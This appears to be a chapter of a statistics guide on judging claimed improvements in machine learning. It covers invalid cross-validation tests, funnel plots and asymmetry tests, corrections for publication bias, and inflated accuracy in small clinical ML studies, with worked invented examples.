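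The breakdown point is also a deliberately harsh test because it removes the leader's best tasks first, much as a rival might choose datasets to suit its own method. A ranking can also pass all three diagnostics and still be wrong, for instance if the test questions for every task leaked into one model's training data. When a lead is fragile, Oh recommends writing that the model "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting the win rate, instead of claiming the state of the art.

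### When the reported p-value is invalid

If a paper reports a significance test, the reader should check what the test counted as an observation. The most common problem involves cross-validation, which researchers use when they have too little data for a separate test set. In the ten-fold version, they divide the data into ten parts, train both models on nine and test them on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. This gives ten measurements of the difference in performance between the two models. A paired t-test treats these measurements as independent, but any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the measurements tend to err in the same direction.

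*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) examined how often researchers make this mistake. Of 1,875 studies in prominent journals that compared models using cross-validation, 54% didn't clearly report a significance test or confidence interval. Only 210 described a relevant test well enough to check, and 204 of those (97%) used one that assumes independence. The problem was about as common in journals with strict reporting policies and in studies that shared their data and code.

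Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in each, choosing the labels independently for each copy. Models trained on the two copies were equally good in expectation, so a valid test should have found a significant difference at most 5% of the time. Across 420 such scenarios, the usual tests found one about 19% of the time. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new divisions of the data, the rate rose to 77%. Repetition produces 300 measurements from the same data, and a test that treats them as independent will find almost any accidental gap significant with enough repetitions.

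A reader can make a rough correction with the corrected resampled t-test, which assumes that the correlation between measurements equals the share of data in each test fold. For one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the reader divides the published t-statistic by about 1.45. A t of 2.5 then falls to 1.7, and its p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.12. For 30 rounds, the divisor is about 5.9. The correction isn't always strict enough. In one set of simulations, its false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of the ten-fold scenarios.

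Zeng and colleagues stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. The estimate of the gap is still reasonable, and a large enough gap would remain significant under a valid test. The problem doesn't affect tests on a single held-out test set, such as the 500 images in the example.

### What a results table leaves out

The calculations so far concern two particular trained models. A claim about two training methods also has to allow for differences between random seeds. Sanchez and colleagues added this to the calculation of Christodoulou and colleagues by including the variance between seeds for each method:

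total error² = test-set error² + seed error of A² + seed error of B²

If each method varies by 1 point between seeds, the total error is at least 1.4 points, even with unlimited images. A 1-point gain from one run of each method would have at least a 24% probability of being a false claim. Sanchez and colleagues took the 1-point figure from studies with between 16 and 188 test images, so it may be too high for larger test sets. Averaging each method's results over several seeds can reduce the error from seed variation.

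The flat prior favors new methods too much because it makes very large gains as plausible as small ones. If the true gaps between new and old models instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability that B is at least as good rises from 20% to 29% at 7% disagreement.

The calculation also does not allow for unreported attempts. If a team tried ten variants that were all exactly as good as B, and any two models disagreed on 7% of the images, the best variant would still beat B by about 1.3 points on average, which is more than the 1-point gain in the example.

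Tuning a model repeatedly on the test set has a similar effect, though the evidence from large benchmarks is fairly reassuring. Mania and colleagues report that a team led by their co-author Benjamin Recht built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark after years of heavy reuse. Scores fell on the new images, but the models that had scored higher on the old images generally still scored higher on the new ones. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between models, which tend to benefit from the same lucky images.

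That reassurance may not extend to medical imaging, because ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while the median segmentation paper used 62. With so few images, a handful of lucky choices during tuning could produce a gain of 0.01, and a reader could tell whether that had happened only by testing both models on new images.

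## Funnel plots and tests for small-study effects

If researchers selectively publish significant results, the published small studies will report larger effects than the big ones, because a small study needs a larger effect to reach significance. Statisticians call any such pattern a small-study effect, whatever its cause. They look for it with a funnel plot, a scatter plot of effect sizes against standard errors. Funnel plots usually accompany a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate.

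### Building the plot

The studies first need a common scale. For outcomes such as success or failure, the usual choice is the log odds ratio. Suppose that 60 of 100 people solve a task with an AI assistant and 45 of 100 solve it without one. The odds of success are 60/40 = 1.5 with the assistant and 45/55 = 0.82 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.83. Its natural logarithm is 0.61. On this scale, zero means no difference, and doubling the odds is as far from zero as halving them. The standard error comes from the four counts:

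√(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/45 + 1/55) ≈ 0.29

The effect is 2.1 standard errors from zero, so it is significant.

A funnel plot shows each study as one point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The vertical axis is inverted, so the largest studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more widely, so an unbiased plot looks like an upside-down funnel. If every study measures the same true effect, about 95% of the points should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the pooled average.

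Significance contours are a second set of lines, centred on zero instead of the average. A study between the lines at plus and minus 1.96 standard errors is not significant at the 5% level. Analysts often add lines for the 1% and 10% levels.

### Fifteen studies, six of them published

Suppose that 15 studies test the assistant and that its true log odds ratio is 0.20. There are three studies of each size:

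| Standard error | Effects found | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.05, 0.20, 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | −0.40, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.60, 0.20, 1.00 | 1.00 |

A meta-analysis usually weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. With all 15 studies, the weighted average is 0.20 and the plot is symmetrical. If only the six significant studies are published, the bottom left corner is empty, and the remaining points run diagonally from the top of the plot to the bottom right, just outside the 5% contour. The weighted average rises to 0.31.

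Contours help to interpret such a gap. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, explain that selective reporting is a plausible cause if the missing studies would have been non-significant, as here. If they would have been significant, the cause is probably something else.

Looking at the plot is not enough, however. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* used simulations to show that, unless there are very many studies, unbiased plots often look lopsided by chance. Most plots with considerable publication bias don't look especially lopsided.

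### Two tests for asymmetry

The Begg-Mazumdar test checks whether less precise studies tend to have larger effects:

1. Subtract the pooled average from each study's effect.
2. Divide the result by its standard error, √(SE² − 1/W), where W is the sum of all the weights. (This is slightly smaller than the study's own standard error because the study contributes to the average.)
3. Take every pair of studies and check whether the one with the larger variance also has the larger result from step 2.
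4. Subtract the number of pairs in the opposite order from the number in the same order, and divide by the total number of pairs. This gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1.

The six published studies make 15 pairs. Fourteen pairs are in the same order and one is tied because its two studies have the same standard error, so τ is 0.93 (p = 0.006). For all 15 studies, τ is zero.

Egger's test uses a regression instead of ranks. Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, fitted the line

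effect/SE = a + b × (1/SE)

Without bias, the line should pass through the origin, so a should be zero. Multiplying both sides by SE gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

effect = b + a × SE

In the line effect = b + a × SE, a is how fast the effect grows as studies become less precise. Fitting the line with weights of 1/SE² gives a = 1.85 (p = 0.003) and b = 0.07 for the six published studies. For all 15 studies, a is zero and b is 0.20.

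Egger and colleagues tried the test on eight medical meta-analyses that could each be compared with a later large trial. Four of the meta-analyses disagreed with the trial, each showing a larger benefit, and the test detected asymmetry in three of them. It detected none in the four that agreed. The Begg-Mazumdar test detected asymmetry in only one of the eight, which suggests that it has less power.

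They also found asymmetry in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading journals and 13% of 38 from the Cochrane database. The 13% is barely above the 10% expected by chance when any p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence of asymmetry, as it did here. They also ran the regression with and without weights and kept whichever result was further from zero, which makes false alarms even more common.

Both tests assume that the studies are independent and that, without bias, effects are unrelated to precision. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry with fewer than 10 studies, so the six here only illustrate the arithmetic.

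### Correcting the average

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds them. *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* calls it probably the most popular method of examining how publication bias might affect a pooled estimate. For the six published studies, it works as follows:

1. Rank the studies by their distance from the average of 0.31. The four furthest away are all on the right. One version of the method, called R₀, subtracts 1 from the length of this run and concludes that three studies are missing on the left.
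2. Trim the three rightmost studies and recalculate the average, which falls to 0.27.
3. Repeat the count around the new average until it stops changing. Here it is still three.
4. Put the trimmed studies back and add their mirror images around 0.27, at −0.06, −0.26 and −0.46.

The corrected average is 0.27, still well above the true 0.20, and the method detects only three of the nine missing studies. It assumes that the complete plot would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest effects. If publication depends on significance, many of the missing studies are near the middle of the plot.

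PET-PEESE corrects the average by regression. PET, the precision-effect test, is the same regression as Egger's, but it uses b, the predicted effect for a study with a standard error of zero. For the six studies, this is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.19. PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, replaces SE with SE²:

effect = b + a × SE²

This gives 0.23. The usual rule is to report the PEESE estimate if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero, and the PET estimate otherwise. Here the PET estimate isn't significant, so the rule selects it, at 0.07, although 0.23 is much closer to the truth. PET tends to be too low when there is a real effect. Nearly all very large studies would then be significant, so selection hardly inflates their results, and the relationship between bias and standard error is curved. A straight line fitted through the smaller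 studies and extended to a standard error of zero therefore falls below the true effect.

PET does better when there is no effect. *Bias detection*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook, simulates 100 studies of a non-existent effect, 96 of which are significant. The ordinary average is 0.27 standard deviations, and PET reduces it to 0.02. Trim-and-fill lowers it only slightly. The chapter also describes 198 published tests of "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Their average effect was 0.62, but the PET estimate was −0.1, not significantly different from zero. A later preregistered replication found no significant effect either.

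PET-PEESE assumes that precision affects results only through bias. According to the chapter, it works poorly when there are few studies, when all of them are small, or when true effects vary widely.

### Asymmetry with nothing missing

Small studies may measure effects that really are larger. Suppose small laboratory studies train every participant to use the assistant, and the true effect there is 0.5, which each study estimates with a standard error of 0.4. In large workplace trials, people get only a written guide, and the true effect is 0.2, estimated with a standard error of 0.1. Egger's line then has a slope of 1 even if every study is published. PET's corrected estimate would be 0.1, which is lower than the true effect in either setting. Good planning can produce the same pattern, because researchers who correctly expect a large effect recruit fewer people.

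Medical researchers have disagreed about why particular funnel plots are asymmetrical. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), whose meta-analysis of hospital care for older people was one of the eight Egger and colleagues examined, replied that its asymmetry was probably due to real differences between the trials. Sterne and colleagues discuss trials of magnesium after a heart attack. Small trials suggested that it saved lives, but a very large one found no benefit. The funnel plot was clearly asymmetrical, but many of the small trials' results were not significant, so selection for significance can't fully explain the asymmetry. Weaker methods in the small trials and improvements in patients' other treatments are also plausible causes.

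A second kind of false alarm occurs because the standard error can depend on the effect size. For a log odds ratio, it depends on the success rates as well as the number of people. With 100 people per group and a 50% success rate in both, the standard error is 0.28. If the assistant raises the success rate in its group to 90%, the standard error is 0.39, so larger effects have larger standard errors even when the studies are the same size. Sterne and colleagues recommend the modified tests of Harbord and Peters, which avoid this link. Cohen's d has a weaker version of the same problem.

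For AUC, a common score for clinical prediction models, the link runs the other way, and higher scores have smaller standard errors. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. With 50 patients of each kind, the standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.052 for an AUC of 0.70 and 0.023 for an AUC of 0.95. High scores therefore look more precise, which can hide a real small-study effect. Converting AUC to log odds only reverses the link, since the standard errors become about 0.25 and 0.48. Using the number of patients as the measure of precision avoids the problem.

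Taking absolute values also creates asymmetry. An analyst who combines studies of unrelated questions, such as the security user studies that Groß collected, has no natural direction to call positive and may plot only the size of each effect. If the true effect is zero, the absolute values of the estimates average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors, so noise alone gives Egger's line a slope of about 0.8. In the invented example, ignoring the signs leaves the average of the three largest studies at 0.20 but raises that of the three smallest to 0.60, even though all 15 studies are on the plot.

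### When papers share a test set

Funnel plots need studies of different sizes. Sterne and colleagues say that tests for funnel plot asymmetry shouldn't be used if all the standard errors are similar, because the points would then lie almost on a horizontal line. This is a serious limitation in machine learning, where papers on the same benchmark usually use the same test questions and so have similar standard errors.

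On the 500-question test in the running example, the standard error of a gap is 1.0 point if the two models disagree on 5% of the questions and 1.7 points if they disagree on 15%. A model can't lead by 10 points unless the two models disagree on at least 10% of the questions, so large gaps tend to have large standard errors even when the tests are the same size. This creates another false alarm.

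The errors are also correlated. Suppose that 20 papers compare new models with the same older model, which happened to score 1 point too low on these questions. Each of the 20 gains is then 1 point too high on average. This shifts the plot to the right without making it asymmetrical, and it violates the tests' assumption that the papers are 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Pooling several benchmarks gives a wider range of test-set sizes. The GLUE test sets that Card and colleagues examined have between 147 and 390,965 questions. But each size then belongs to a different task, and some tasks had more room for improvement than others, so a trend across test sets could reflect differences between the tasks instead of selective reporting.

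If researchers publish only significant gains on a shared test set, the points on the funnel plot form a horizontal band with the left side missing. Methods such as z-curve, which use the distribution of significant results, don't need studies of different sizes.

### Three applications to AI

Human evaluations vary more in size than tests on a shared benchmark. Card and colleagues examined human evaluations from 2019, including 117 comparisons, from 41 papers, between a new language system and its best rival. Many papers left out details needed for a standard error, so the researchers measured precision by the number of rated items. Larger studies reported slightly smaller gains, but the correlation was not significant (τ = −0.07, p = 0.32). The researchers excluded two large negative results from studies with 500 items, which would have exaggerated the trend.

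They rightly drew no strong conclusion from this. Even if all 117 comparisons were independent, a rough 95% interval for τ would run from −0.19 to 0.05, so a modest small-study effect is quite possible. Comparisons from the same paper are probably related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The number of items is also an imperfect measure of precision, because precision depends on the number of raters too.

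Two meta-analyses of experiments with people had more data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system of AI agents that finds studies of people working with generative AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, combined 133 studies of language models in education. Both used Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples:

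| Outcome | Effect sizes | Average g | Egger's test | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | p < 0.001 | 0 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | p = 0.098 | 0 |
| Students' knowledge and skills | 123 | 0.75 | p = 0.0003 | 0 |
| Students' communication and collaboration | 11 | 0.75 | p = 0.80 | 0 |
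| Students' autonomy and motivation | 54 | 0.65 | p = 0.002 | 0 |

In the first row, smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a small-study effect and that trim-and-fill can't determine whether it is. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, so they would have missed unpublished failures. But about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences (heterogeneity) rather than chance, so the pattern could well have a cause other than selective reporting.

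Vaccaro and colleagues treat the p-value of 0.098 in the second row as non-significant, although it would have indicated asymmetry under Egger and colleagues' original threshold of 0.1. This comparison can itself produce a small-study effect. If the person and the AI are equally good alone, the higher of their two measured scores is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors, an example of the winner's curse. That is 0.13 standard deviations with 20 observations per score, but 0.04 with 200. Small experiments would therefore make teamwork look worse than large ones would, even if every experiment were published.

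Huang and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry doesn't threaten their main findings. They rely partly on trim-and-fill and partly on the fail-safe N, the number of unpublished studies with no effect that would make the average non-significant, which was 4,583 for knowledge and skills. *Bias detection* calls this measure outdated. It also doesn't measure how much publication bias inflates the average effect, and bias could double that average and still leave it highly significant.

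Huang and colleagues' breakdown by sample size is more informative. For knowledge and skills, the average effect was 0.79 in studies with up to 50 participants and 0.64 in those with more than 100, which was not a significant difference. Some benefit is therefore likely, although even a study of 100 students needs an effect of about 0.4 to be significant. For autonomy and motivation, the average fell from 1.04 to 0.47 between the same groups. They suggest that small programmes are better at developing independence. This may be true, but selective publication would produce a similar pattern, because a study of 50 students needs an effect of nearly 0.6 to be significant. The funnel plot can't distinguish between the two explanations.

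### Why the tests disagree

In three of the five rows, Egger's test found clear asymmetry but trim-and-fill added no studies. The two methods can disagree because Egger's test checks for a trend across all the studies, while the R₀ version of trim-and-fill depends on which side the most extreme studies are on.

A single extreme result can change the outcome of all these methods. Suppose that, in the invented example, the unpublished study with an effect of −0.60 had been published, leaving eight studies missing instead of nine. It would be the study furthest from the average, and it would be on the left, so R₀ would estimate that no studies are missing. Another version, L₀, which adds up the ranks of all the studies on the right, would estimate that two are missing. The p-value of Egger's test would rise from 0.003 to about 0.4. Extreme results on both sides are common when true effects vary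 as widely as they do in research on human-AI collaboration.

Such disagreements also occur in practice. In *Effects of psychosocial support interventions on survival*, a medical meta-analysis, L₀ estimated one missing study in one set of results and R₀ estimated four. In another set, L₀ estimated eight and R₀ estimated none. In *Occupational pesticide exposure increases risk of acute myeloid leukemia*, Egger's test detected no asymmetry (p = 0.95) but two versions of trim-and-fill added studies, the reverse of the pattern in the AI studies.

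The two asymmetry tests can also give conflicting results. In an example from *Bias Detection in Meta-analysis*, by the statistics program StatsDirect, the same data give a p-value of 0.45 on the Begg-Mazumdar test and less than 0.0001 on Egger's. The Begg-Mazumdar test uses ranks, which don't reflect how much the effects differ, while Egger's regression uses those differences and gives precise studies more weight. This usually makes Egger's test more powerful, but it also means a few very large studies can determine its result.

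P-values for asymmetry also depend heavily on the number of studies, so *Examining and Interpreting Doi Plot Asymmetry in Meta‐Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends avoiding them. Even a slight trend can be significant with the 451 experiments behind the first row of the table, while a strong one can go undetected with 11 effect sizes, as in the fourth row. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, therefore treats a non-significant test as inconclusive, not as evidence that a literature is unbiased. In earlier simulations that Schimmack cites, some tests could detect bias when every non-significant result was missing, but their power fell sharply when as few as 10% of those results were included.

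With so many methods available, an analyst can nearly always find one that detects no bias. Sterne and colleagues recommend choosing the test in advance and reporting every test used. They also suggest checking more directly by searching clinical trial registers for studies that researchers started but never published. Most machine-learning experiments have no such register, so they can't be checked this way.

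## Reported accuracy and sample size in clinical machine learning

Medical studies of machine learning vary much more in size than papers that share a benchmark, so small-study effects are easier to see in them. A typical study trains a model to distinguish patients from healthy people using brain scans or speech recordings, then reports how often the model is right. Some have 30 participants and others have more than 1,000, and the larger studies tend to report lower accuracy.

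Varoquaux and Cheplygina plotted this pattern for Alzheimer's disease by combining six reviews that cover more than 500 publications (elsewhere they give the number of studies as 478). Larger datasets had not improved accuracy, particularly in predicting whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will get worse, the question that matters most to doctors. On large samples, however, later studies did better than earlier ones, so the methods had improved.

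Schizophrenia research shows the same pattern. In *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, Schnack and Kahn (2016) report that small studies can reach an accuracy of 90% or more, but the highest accuracy falls steadily as samples grow beyond 100 people and is below 70% in samples of more than 300. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports that accuracy correlates with sample size at −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first-episode psychosis, after excluding one outlier.

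A learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the amount of training data, normally rises and then levels off. Reported accuracy instead falls from smaller studies to larger ones. Schnack and Kahn point out, however, that accuracy rises with the number of people within a single sample of schizophrenia patients.

### Luck, leakage or easier patients

Selective publication can produce this pattern because small studies give noisy results. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports a model that was 61% accurate when trained and tested on brain scans from 1,868 people, some with major depression and some healthy. The researchers then drew smaller samples from the same people, as if each were a separate study. Accuracy reached as high as 95% in samples of 20 and 75% in samples of 100. Both figures are about three standard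 errors above 61%, which is roughly what chance should produce in the highest result from many samples.

All the samples came from the same population, so the high scores can't be explained by patients who were easier to classify. But chance lowers some scores too, so it raises the average published accuracy only if the unlucky studies stay unpublished. The experiment also showed that it takes a large test set, not just a large dataset, to protect against misleading results.

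Overfitting and leakage can raise the average reported accuracy even if every study is published. Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during development. Suppose a scan provides 1,000 measurements, none related to the disease. Among 40 people, the measurement that best matches the diagnosis will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with it by chance. Among 1,000 people, the correlation is about 0.1. If researchers use everyone's data to choose the best measurements before setting some people aside for testing, the model will appear to work, especially in a small study.

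*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that researchers frequently made this mistake, choosing features before splitting the data, and that most studies had fewer than 100 participants. Some leakage doesn't shrink with sample size. Varoquaux and Cheplygina give the example of chest X-rays of collapsed lungs that show the drain doctors use to treat the condition. A model can learn to recognize the drain instead of the collapsed lung, however many X-rays there are.

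Schnack and Kahn favour a third explanation, that small studies have more uniform patients. A small study can apply strict criteria and recruit locally, while a large one has to relax its criteria and recruit over a wider area. The large study's lower accuracy would then accurately reflect the harder task of classifying more varied patients, and the small study's accuracy would be correct for its own patients.

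These explanations imply different findings. Selection removes low results, so reported accuracy should vary less across published small studies than it would by chance. Overfitting raises the results of all small studies without narrowing their spread. If small studies have more uniform patients, their models should stay accurate on new patients of the same kind but lose that accuracy on a broader group. The depression experiment shows that luck and selection are enough to produce the very high scores, but not how much each cause contributes to the published pattern.

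### A learning curve hidden by selection

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to recover the true learning curve from published results alone. In their model, a study of n people obtains an accuracy of

A + αn^β + ζ/√n + chance error

A is the accuracy that models in the field would approach with unlimited data. The second term is the shortfall due to limited data; α and β are both negative, so it shrinks as n grows. The third term is the inflation from overfitting. It has √n in the denominator because reusing a test set of n people t times can inflate accuracy by an amount that grows with √(t/n). The chance error has a standard deviation of c/√n.

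The team publishes the result only if it reaches a threshold, γ. If m is the sum of the first three terms and k = (γ − m)/(c/√n), the average published accuracy is

m + (c/√n) × φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k))

where φ and Φ are again the height of the normal curve and the area to its left. The table uses the parameters of one of Saidi and colleagues' simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.50) and an invented publication threshold of 75%:

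| People | True accuracy | Average with overfitting | Average published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.7% | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| 200 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 77.3% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

True accuracy rises with sample size while published accuracy falls. With these numbers, overfitting flattens the curve and selection makes it slope downwards.

The method needs only each study's sample size and reported accuracy. The estimation has five steps:

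1. Discard roughly the lowest tenth of the accuracies as outliers, allowing for sample size.
2. Take the lowest remaining accuracy among studies of neighbouring sizes as the publication threshold.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the reported accuracies at each sample size.
4. Search for the values of A, α, β, ζ and c that best reproduce those means and variances. The variances matter because selection reduces the spread and overfitting doesn't.
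5. Repeat the process on 10,000 bootstrap samples of the studies to get confidence intervals.

Saidi and colleagues tested the method on simulated literatures. In some, they generated accuracies directly from the model. In others, 20 imaginary teams chose features before splitting their data and published only results above a threshold. The estimated curves were close to the true ones in both cases.

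### How the estimates compare with later studies

They then applied the method to published studies of brain disorders and compared three of the estimated limits with larger studies that appeared later. In their 2024 preprint, Saidi and colleagues list the original studies, so it is possible to add the plain average of the published accuracies, which corrects for nothing:

| Condition (brain scans) | Studies | Plain average | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
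|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 31 | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 |
| Schizophrenia | 57 | about 0.80 | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Autism | 17 | 0.87 | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 |

Two of the three later results fall within the intervals, which Saidi and colleagues count in the model's favour. But the plain average was closer than the corrected estimate to the later result for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and the two were equally far off for autism. The comparison is rough, because the plain average doesn't estimate a limit and the later studies may also be too optimistic. Still, these three cases provide no evidence that the correction improves on the plain average.

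Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism result fell short of the estimate because the later study's model could be improved. That is possible, but if a low result only means the model has room for improvement, it can't count against the estimate. A simpler explanation is that the autism studies showed little downward trend for the method to correct, since the largest of them, with 640 people, reported an accuracy of 0.90. A separate set of autism studies, which used several kinds of data, gave a limit of 0.72, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.77 that doesn't overlap the first estimate's interval.

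The largest correction was for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The 20 published accuracies averaged 0.76, but the estimated limit was 0.59, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.68. The lower end is no better than a coin toss and was also the lowest value the search allowed. For speech recordings, the estimated limit was 0.79 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.76 for other cognitive impairment.

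### What the published accuracies can't confirm

Saidi and colleagues prove that the true mean and variance can be recovered when results are selected by a fixed cut-off, even an unknown one, if there are enough published results at each sample size. Their first simulation had 100 teams at each size, but 20 of the 25 sample sizes in the Alzheimer's studies occur only once. A single study gives no information about the spread at its sample size, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

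Four of the model's assumptions are hard or impossible to check from published accuracies:

- Publication depends on a sharp threshold. In reality, a low result probably just has a smaller chance of publication. The method discards the lowest results partly to make the data fit this assumption, although they are the best evidence of how strict the selection is.
- Overfitting shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Leakage like the chest drains doesn't, so the method would treat it as real accuracy.
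- The learning curve and overfitting have different shapes. If β were −0.5, both terms would be proportional to 1/√n, and no amount of data could separate them. The proof excludes values near −0.5, but the search doesn't.
- All studies in a field share one average learning curve. If small studies had easier patients, the method would mistake their real advantage for overfitting or selection.

### A blinded test on autism

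A prediction contest avoids most of these assumptions because the organizers keep the test data private and score every entry. In 2018, Traut, Heuer and colleagues invited teams to predict autism diagnoses from brain scans of more than 2,000 people, a contest they describe in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (2022). Teams could develop their models on scans from 1,150 people. The organizers kept the scans of the other 967 private, including previously unpublished ones from a Paris hospital. Sixty-one teams made 589 submissions.

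A combination of the ten best models reached an AUC of 0.80 on the private data, where guessing would give 0.5. If the combined model's scores are normally distributed with equal spread among patients and healthy people, this corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 72% when the two groups are the same size. Earlier papers had reported accuracies above 95%, one of them from only 50 autistic people and 42 others.

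The contest also measured overfitting directly. Some final submissions had an AUC above 0.8 on the public data but lost that advantage on the private data. Submissions with public scores between 0.6 and 0.8 performed similarly on both. Some contestants overfitted even though they knew that only the private score counted. Researchers who publish the score they tuned their model on have less protection against overfitting.

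The contest result can also be used to check Saidi and colleagues' estimates. Their accuracy limit of 0.87 for brain scans would require an AUC of about 0.94, but Traut and colleagues project that even a sample of 10,000 people would raise the AUC only to 0.83, or an accuracy of about 0.75. This suggests that the 0.87 limit is much too high, and agrees better with the estimate of 0.72 from the other set of studies.

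The contest gives mixed evidence on whether more uniform patients are easier to classify. Accuracy rose steadily as the organizers added training data from sites with different recruitment policies, and Traut and colleagues conclude that sample size, not differences between people, is the main limit. But they measured accuracy on the same private group each time, so the result shows only that varied training data helps. It doesn't show that a uniform group of patients would be just as hard to classify. When they tried the combined model on 628 people from another project, the AUC fell to 0.72. They suspect that differences in IQ caused the drop. Part of it may also be a winner's curse, since they had chosen the ten models for their scores on the private group, but both groups were large enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

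### 451 results from neurosurgery

These causes are difficult to separate with a funnel plot, as a review of a much larger literature shows. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies. The 451 that reported a combinable AUC had an average of 0.86. Egger's test gave an intercept of 4.38 (95% interval 3.61 to 5.16), so less precise studies tended to report higher AUCs.

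Ghimire and colleagues found almost no AUCs below 0.70, the conventional minimum for acceptable performance, and consider this consistent with selective publication and selective reporting of outcomes. They also list other possible causes, including differences in task difficulty and the mathematical link between an AUC and its standard error.

The analysis converted AUCs to log odds, a scale on which higher AUCs have larger standard errors. That link could account for the whole intercept, even if no studies are missing. In studies of 50 patients with the condition and 50 without it, plotting log odds against standard error gives a line between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.95 with a slope of about 9, which is twice the reported intercept.

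The shortage of low results is also weaker evidence than it appears. Ghimire and colleagues estimate that 95% of true AUCs in such studies lie between 0.68 and 0.94, which implies that only about 3% are below 0.70. Among the reported AUCs, 35 (7.8%) were below 0.70, so low results are no rarer than this estimate predicts, although selection may also have distorted the estimated range.

Overfitting should be less of a problem in studies that tested their models on separate patients, but the 241 studies that did so also had an average AUC of 0.86. Ghimire and colleagues conclude that the weakest studies aren't responsible for the high average. This doesn't rule out selective publication, because a team whose model fails on new patients may not publish the result. Ghimire and colleagues rated about 90% of all the studies at high risk of bias, and advise readers to treat the reported AUCs as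 optimistic upper bounds.

Using sample size avoids this link. In Ghimire and colleagues' analysis, sample size explained only 3.6% of the variation in true AUCs between studies, while the branch of neurosurgery explained 24.9%. Average AUC also differed widely between tasks. It was 0.91 for identifying a tumour mutation from scans and 0.73 for predicting whether epilepsy surgery would stop a patient's seizures. Comparing large and small studies of the same task would be more informative than a funnel plot of all 451.

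## Power estimates and the distribution of p-values

Funnel plots need studies of different sizes, and a link between study size and effect size can have many causes. Other methods check whether a literature has more significant results than expected from its statistical power. In a large collection of tests, the share of significant results should be close to the tests' average power. Chance can raise the share well above that average in a few studies, but is unlikely to do so across a whole literature.

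Psychology journals do badly on this check, since their rate of positive results is higher than the average power of almost any field. *Bias detection* cites a 1959 count in which 286 of 294 articles (97%) reported rejecting their null hypothesis. In a more recent comparison, 96% of ordinary articles reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone has collected the data.

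### One hundred tests, 75 of them published

Suppose that 100 teams each compare a new model, A, with an older one, B, on their own set of 3,800 questions. As in the running example, the models disagree on 10% of questions and A is truly 1 percentage point better. The standard error is 0.51 points, so the true gap is about 1.96 standard errors and each test has 50% power. A team's z-score is its observed gap divided by the standard error. Now suppose that half of the non-significant results are never published:

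| z-score | Tests run | Tests published |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.57 | 35 | 17 |
| 1.57 to 1.96 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.96 to 2.35 | 15 | 15 |
| Above 2.35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The average published gap rises from 1 point to 1.14, and the share of significant results rises from 50% to 50/75, or 67%. Schimmack uses the same two percentages to illustrate the difference between the observed discovery rate, here 67%, and the expected discovery rate, the 50% that average power predicts. Readers can calculate the observed rate from the 75 published tests, but they have to estimate the expected rate.

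### The excess-significance test

The estimate is easy if readers know the true effect from another source, such as a much larger study. If the true gap is 1 point, they should expect 37.5 of 75 tests to be significant. Finding 50 would be very surprising (p = 0.004).

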